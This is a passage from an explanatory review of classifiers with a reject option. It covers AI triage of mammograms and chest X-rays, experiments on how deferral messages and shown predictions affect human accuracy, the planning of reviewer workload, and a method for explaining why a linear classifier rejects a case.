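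The mix of cases changes much less if the software also decides the cases it confidently classifies as positive. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study of this design by Verboom and colleagues, published in *Radiology*. They used 41,469 past examinations, half to set the thresholds and half for testing. Their neural network produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty, and radiologists read the examinations where the uncertainty was high. Cancer was present in 8.6 per 1,000 of the uncertain examinations and 9.8 per 1,000 of the certain ones, so the cancer rate among the examinations radiologists read would hardly have changed.

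The radiologists would still have received the harder examinations. The area under the network's ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.96 on the certain examinations and 0.87 on the uncertain ones. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be in the uncertain group. The software would have decided 38% of the examinations, with almost the same rates of detection and recall as two radiologists.

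It would also have made 19% of the recall decisions without any radiologist. Most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and Verboom suggests that radiologists could also review the software's recalls. That would return the obvious cancers to the cases radiologists read and raise the share of cancers in those cases.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian proposal with a single threshold, under which a radiologist would read only the examinations that software rated as high-risk. In a study of 30,724 past examinations, Moshina and colleagues found that this would reduce human reading by about 70% but leave 2.7% of the cancers found at screening undetected. Many of the examinations sent to radiologists would be false alarms.

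The Dutch and Norwegian results come from simulations on old examinations, and PRAIM's radiologists kept reading the easy cases. None of these studies followed radiologists who spent months reading only referred examinations, so the worry that such work would change their judgement remains untested.

### Telling people that the model has withheld its prediction

A designer also has to decide what the specialist sees. One option is to show the doubtful prediction as advice, but people may follow it when it is wrong. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study in *Radiology* in which radiologists read 60 mammograms. On cancers that the software had wrongly marked as clear, radiologists without the software had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it.

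Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested several messages on the same people, who judged whether photographs from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The software was again a set of image classifiers rather than a support vector classifier, but it too had an upper and a lower threshold. A search using labels that volunteers had given earlier had found the pair of thresholds that made people and software most accurate together.

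The 198 participants, recruited online, each judged 80 rejected photographs. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model's prediction was right for exactly half of them. With each photograph, participants learned that the model had deferred, what it would have predicted, both, or neither.

| | Not told that the model deferred | Told that the model deferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% correct | 61.9% correct |
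| Prediction shown | about 57% correct | about 59% correct |

(The lower row follows from the averages that Bondi and colleagues print.)

Participants did better when told that a case had been deferred, but telling them the model's prediction made them do worse. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral message led participants to think the photograph was difficult and look harder, but they did not record how long anyone looked.

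The evidence of harm was better. Seeing a correct prediction raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so the prediction changed few answers, but they were close to guessing when it was wrong and so were easier to sway. Participants were also more likely to follow the prediction when they were unsure of their own answer. People are most often unsure about rejected cases, so showing them the classifier's prediction can do the most harm there.

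The experiment also shows that people's past accuracy can mislead a designer. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of all photographs, but the online participants did only slightly better than chance on the rejected ones. The software's own answer was right for 57.7% of rejected photographs in the full test data, compared with half in the experiment. Adjusting for this difference raises the participants' accuracy by about one point, to roughly 60% without any message and 63% with the deferral message. Handing over these photographs would then improve on the software's accuracy by about two points without a message and five with the deferral message. Experienced volunteers might do better than people recruited online. Two experts who took the same test also improved when they knew about the deferral, although the software's prediction affected them somewhat differently.

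### Partly blank results

Medical software often reports on several conditions at once and may withhold only some of its predictions. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* studies a neural network that looks for four conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung. The paper measures doubt about each condition by the entropy of its estimated probability, H(p) in the double hinge loss, which is highest at a probability of 50% and falls off equally on both sides. Rejecting a finding when its entropy exceeds 0.50, for example, means rejecting probabilities between 20% and 80%. A separate entropy limit for each disease can change the width of this band but not its centre, so missed diseases and false alarms still count equally.

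That version sends an image to a radiologist only if the network is uncertain about all four conditions, so an image with one confident finding and three doubtful ones counts as accepted. In a revised manuscript, *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), the network withholds each finding separately. When it kept 70% of its findings on one public collection of X-rays, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) rose by 0.04 to 0.09.

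Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, covers the *Scientific Reports* version and says that handing difficult scans back to radiologists reduces errors by up to a third. The reduction applies only to the findings the network keeps. The tests used labelled image collections, so they do not show how many errors radiologists would make on the 30% that the network rejects.

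A radiologist using such a system would see an image with some findings filled in and others blank. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how clinicians respond to this. They asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each cause has its own treatment.

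Every clinician treated three patients without software and then six with it. A random half saw all of the software's predictions. The other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions most likely to mislead them. No thresholds were involved in choosing these. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and added a few correct ones, about 11% of those hidden, to imitate an imperfect system. For the conditions with such predictions, the results were:

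| | Treatment accuracy | Unneeded treatments (false positive rate) | Missed treatments (false negative rate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No software | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Misleading predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed treatments. The difference in accuracy between the first and last rows could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

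Most of the benefit of withholding misleading predictions disappears if a missed treatment does more harm than an unneeded one. If half the patients have the condition, and a missed treatment costs 5 and an unneeded one costs 1, as in the earlier examples, the average cost per decision is 0.98 without software, 1.30 with the misleading predictions shown and 1.26 with them withheld. Withholding them therefore reverses only about a seventh of the increase in cost, although it recovers five of the twelve points of accuracy lost.

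The clinicians may have taken a blank to mean that the condition was absent. They had ticked a box to confirm that a blank did not mean this, but they may not have kept this in mind. Alternatively, they may have thought more readily of the conditions that had a visible prediction. Only the first explanation can apply to a two-class classifier, because it has just one prediction to withhold.

Clinicians who had never used decision-support software missed treatments 13 percentage points more often when the model deferred than when they worked without software. For clinicians who had used it, the difference was 2 percentage points. This suggests that training could help, but the experienced group also included more men, physicians and older people, and the study was too small to separate these effects.

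Real thresholds would also hide far more correct predictions than this experiment did. On the vertebral column data, the support vector classifier would have been right about 19 of the 35 test patients it rejected, so hiding its predictions would keep those 19 correct answers from the specialist along with 16 errors. Neither experiment tested whether people do better with or without advice of that quality.

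More recent results on mammograms look better. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a December 2026 conference talk by Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do. Their system sorts predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, for which radiologists are advised to rely on their own judgement. Sensitivity was 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with ordinary software and 61.7% with no software. Specificity did not differ significantly.

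If these figures hold up, advice to rely on one's own judgement need not lead people to miss more disease. But when readers worked without software, a third of the examinations they called clear contained cancer, so the test set must have had a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. Bahl calls for larger studies with radiologists.

### Planning the reviewers' workload

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, search for the best pair of thresholds on the class probability, given a limit on the number of cases that people can review. Repeating the search for different limits gives a curve of performance against workload.

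The curve flattens because each further review removes fewer errors. A reviewer who never makes mistakes removes an average of 0.5 errors per case when the class probability is 0.5, but only 0.05 when it is 0.95. Reviewing the cases closest to 0.5 first, as in Chow's rule, therefore reduces total errors fastest. If the goal is to maximize the F-measure instead, the most useful cases to review may not lie evenly around 0.5, because the best cut-off without review is half the highest F-measure the classifier can reach. For example, a classifier with a maximum F-measure of 0.88 should have a cut-off of 0.44.

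In a simulation with 10,000 cases, half with probabilities mostly near 0.9 and half mostly near 0.1, reviewing 20% of the cases raised the F-measure from about 0.88 to about 0.93. Muric and Minton also applied the method to their own software for matching database records, and obtained an F-measure above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed. However, they had no true labels for these records and calculated the F-measure from the software's own probabilities, so the result depends on those probabilities being right.

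Their assumption that reviewers are perfect affects the plan more than they suggest. Under the deferral rule, review reduces errors only where the reviewer is more likely to be right than the classifier. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time therefore adds errors where the class probability is above 95% or below 5%. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were right 62% of the time without software, so their review would help only where the class probability is between 38% and 62%. Using the whole review budget never lowers accuracy if reviewers are perfect, but with real reviewers it may be better to leave part of it unused.

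The number of reviews is also a poor measure of reviewing time, because rejected cases take longer. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with a normal tag, 30 seconds on those without a prediction and 99 seconds on those that triggered the alert system. The averages were 39 seconds with a normal tag and 67 seconds without one. Clearing all the examinations with a normal tag, which were 57% of the total, would therefore save only about 43% of the reading time. This figure is uncertain because Eisemann and colleagues could not time the radiologists who worked without the software.

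Bondi and colleagues' estimate has the same problem on a larger scale. They calculate that rejecting 1% of photographs would reduce the monthly work from 302 hours to 3. They get 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for each of 109,000 photographs, but they also estimate that easy ones take one second. On that basis, people would need about 33 hours to look at all the photographs. The saving is still large, but about a tenth of the one they report.

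Other published savings are measured in readings, not minutes. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 90% of examinations to one reader instead of two and reduced the workload by 44.3%. Halving the readings for 90% of examinations would cut total readings by 45%, almost the same figure. If the remaining 10% are the difficult examinations, the saving in hours must be smaller.

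Workload can also change after a system goes into use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software could reduce reading time by 32% in a simulation where it replaced the second reader. When the software ran alongside live screening at 12 sites, the data had shifted and the threshold needed adjusting. With two thresholds, such a shift changes how many cases fall between them, so a hospital may have too few or too many radiologists on duty.

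### Explaining a rejection

Specialists might work faster if they knew why the classifier had rejected a case. Rocha Filho and colleagues designed their method for this purpose. Their explanation of a rejection is a list of feature values that guarantees it: as long as those features keep their values, the classifier rejects the case whatever values the other features take within their permitted ranges. The algorithm is short:

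1. Start with a list of all the features and their values.
2. Take one feature off the list and let it vary over its whole range, together with any features already dropped.
3. If the score could then leave the rejection region, put the feature back. Otherwise, leave it off.
4. Do the same for every other feature in turn.

In the running example, the weights are −0.8 and 2, the intercept is 0.05, and both features lie between 0 and 1. The case (0.6, 0.2) has a score of −0.48 + 0.4 + 0.05 = −0.03, which is between the thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, so the classifier rejects it.

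The first step is to drop the first feature, x₁, from the list. The second feature stays at 0.2, so the score is 0.45 − 0.8x₁. This ranges from −0.35 to 0.45, which is always between the thresholds, so x₁ stays off the list. If the second feature varies too, the score can be anything from −0.75 to 2.05. The classifier could predict either class, so the second feature goes back on the list. The explanation is that the second feature equals 0.2, which guarantees rejection whatever the value of x₁.

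A specialist would learn more from a range than from a single value. In this example, any value of the second feature from 0.125 to 0.225 guarantees rejection, whatever the first feature is. Rocha Filho and colleagues propose such ranges as future work.

The weights alone would not give these explanations. For the case (0.0526, 0.3), the first feature alone guarantees the positive class when there is no reject option, even though that feature has the smaller weight. With thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, the classifier still predicts the positive class, but it takes both features to guarantee that class, because the score has to stay above 0.5 rather than zero.

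### Why the explanations of rejections are long

The algorithm can drop only so many features from a rejected case, because the score must stay between the two thresholds. When a feature varies from 0 to 1, the score varies over a range equal to the size of that feature's weight. If several features vary at once, their ranges add up. The sizes of the dropped weights therefore cannot add up to more than t+ − t−, the gap between the thresholds. In the example the gap is 1, so this limit allows dropping the feature with weight −0.8 but not the one with weight 2.

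When the rejection region is narrow, the specialist receives fewer cases, but the explanation of each one is longer. The sonar classifier has 60 features and a gap of only 0.53. Explanations of its rejected cases contained 56 features on average, so the algorithm could drop only about four. On the breast cancer data, explanations of rejections used 27 of the 30 features.

The order in which the algorithm takes the features can also change the answer. For the rejected patient from the vertebral column data, whose score was 0.583, the algorithm drops only the lumbar lordosis angle when it takes the six measurements in the dataset's order. With that angle free to vary, the score ranges from −0.04 to 0.82, inside the thresholds of −0.33 and 0.84. If the sacral slope varied too, the score could reach 0.89, so the sacral slope stays on the list.

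In the reverse order, the algorithm drops the sacral slope and keeps the lordosis angle. Both explanations are minimal, in that neither can lose another feature, but they include different measurements. Rocha Filho and colleagues highlight this patient because the dropped measurement has a larger weight than one that remains. The order of the features caused this, so a surgeon should not conclude that the lordosis angle is irrelevant and the sacral slope important.

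The method also lets every feature vary independently. In a real patient, pelvic incidence equals pelvic tilt plus sacral slope, so any two determine the third. The guarantee therefore covers combinations of measurements that no patient can have, which may keep unnecessary features on the list.

### Speed, and the missing test with specialists

Rocha Filho and colleagues compared their method with Anchors, a widely used program that looks for a short explanation by examining inputs close to the case being explained. Anchors works with almost any classifier, but the classifier may still give a different outcome for another input that fits the explanation.

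The new method took 0.86 seconds on average to explain a positive prediction on the sonar data, while Anchors took 246 seconds, about 286 times as long. For rejected sonar cases, the new method took 1.27 seconds and Anchors took 258. The new method takes longer on rejections because it has to check both edges of the rejection region. Its advantage shrinks when there are fewer features. On the diabetes data, which have eight features, it explained a rejection in 0.16 seconds, compared with 0.27 for Anchors. The new method could be faster, because it calls a general optimisation program for checks that need only a few additions when the score is linear.

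Anchors sometimes gave much shorter explanations than the new method. For breast cancer cases with a positive prediction, its explanations used 7.7 features on average, compared with 23.1 for the new method. The shorter explanations came without a guarantee, but a busy doctor might still find them more useful than a guaranteed list of 23 measurements.

Rocha Filho and colleagues expect explanations to reduce specialists' workload, but they measured only computing time and explanation length, and no specialist took part. A list of 56 features out of 60 seems unlikely to save anyone much reading. It may have one advantage over the score, which is that it does not directly reveal which way the classifier leans. A score of 0.583 reveals a leaning towards illness, and in Bondi and colleagues' experiment, revealing the model's answer made people less accurate. An experiment could give specialists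 the same rejected cases with the deferral message alone, with the list or with the score, and record their errors and the time they take.
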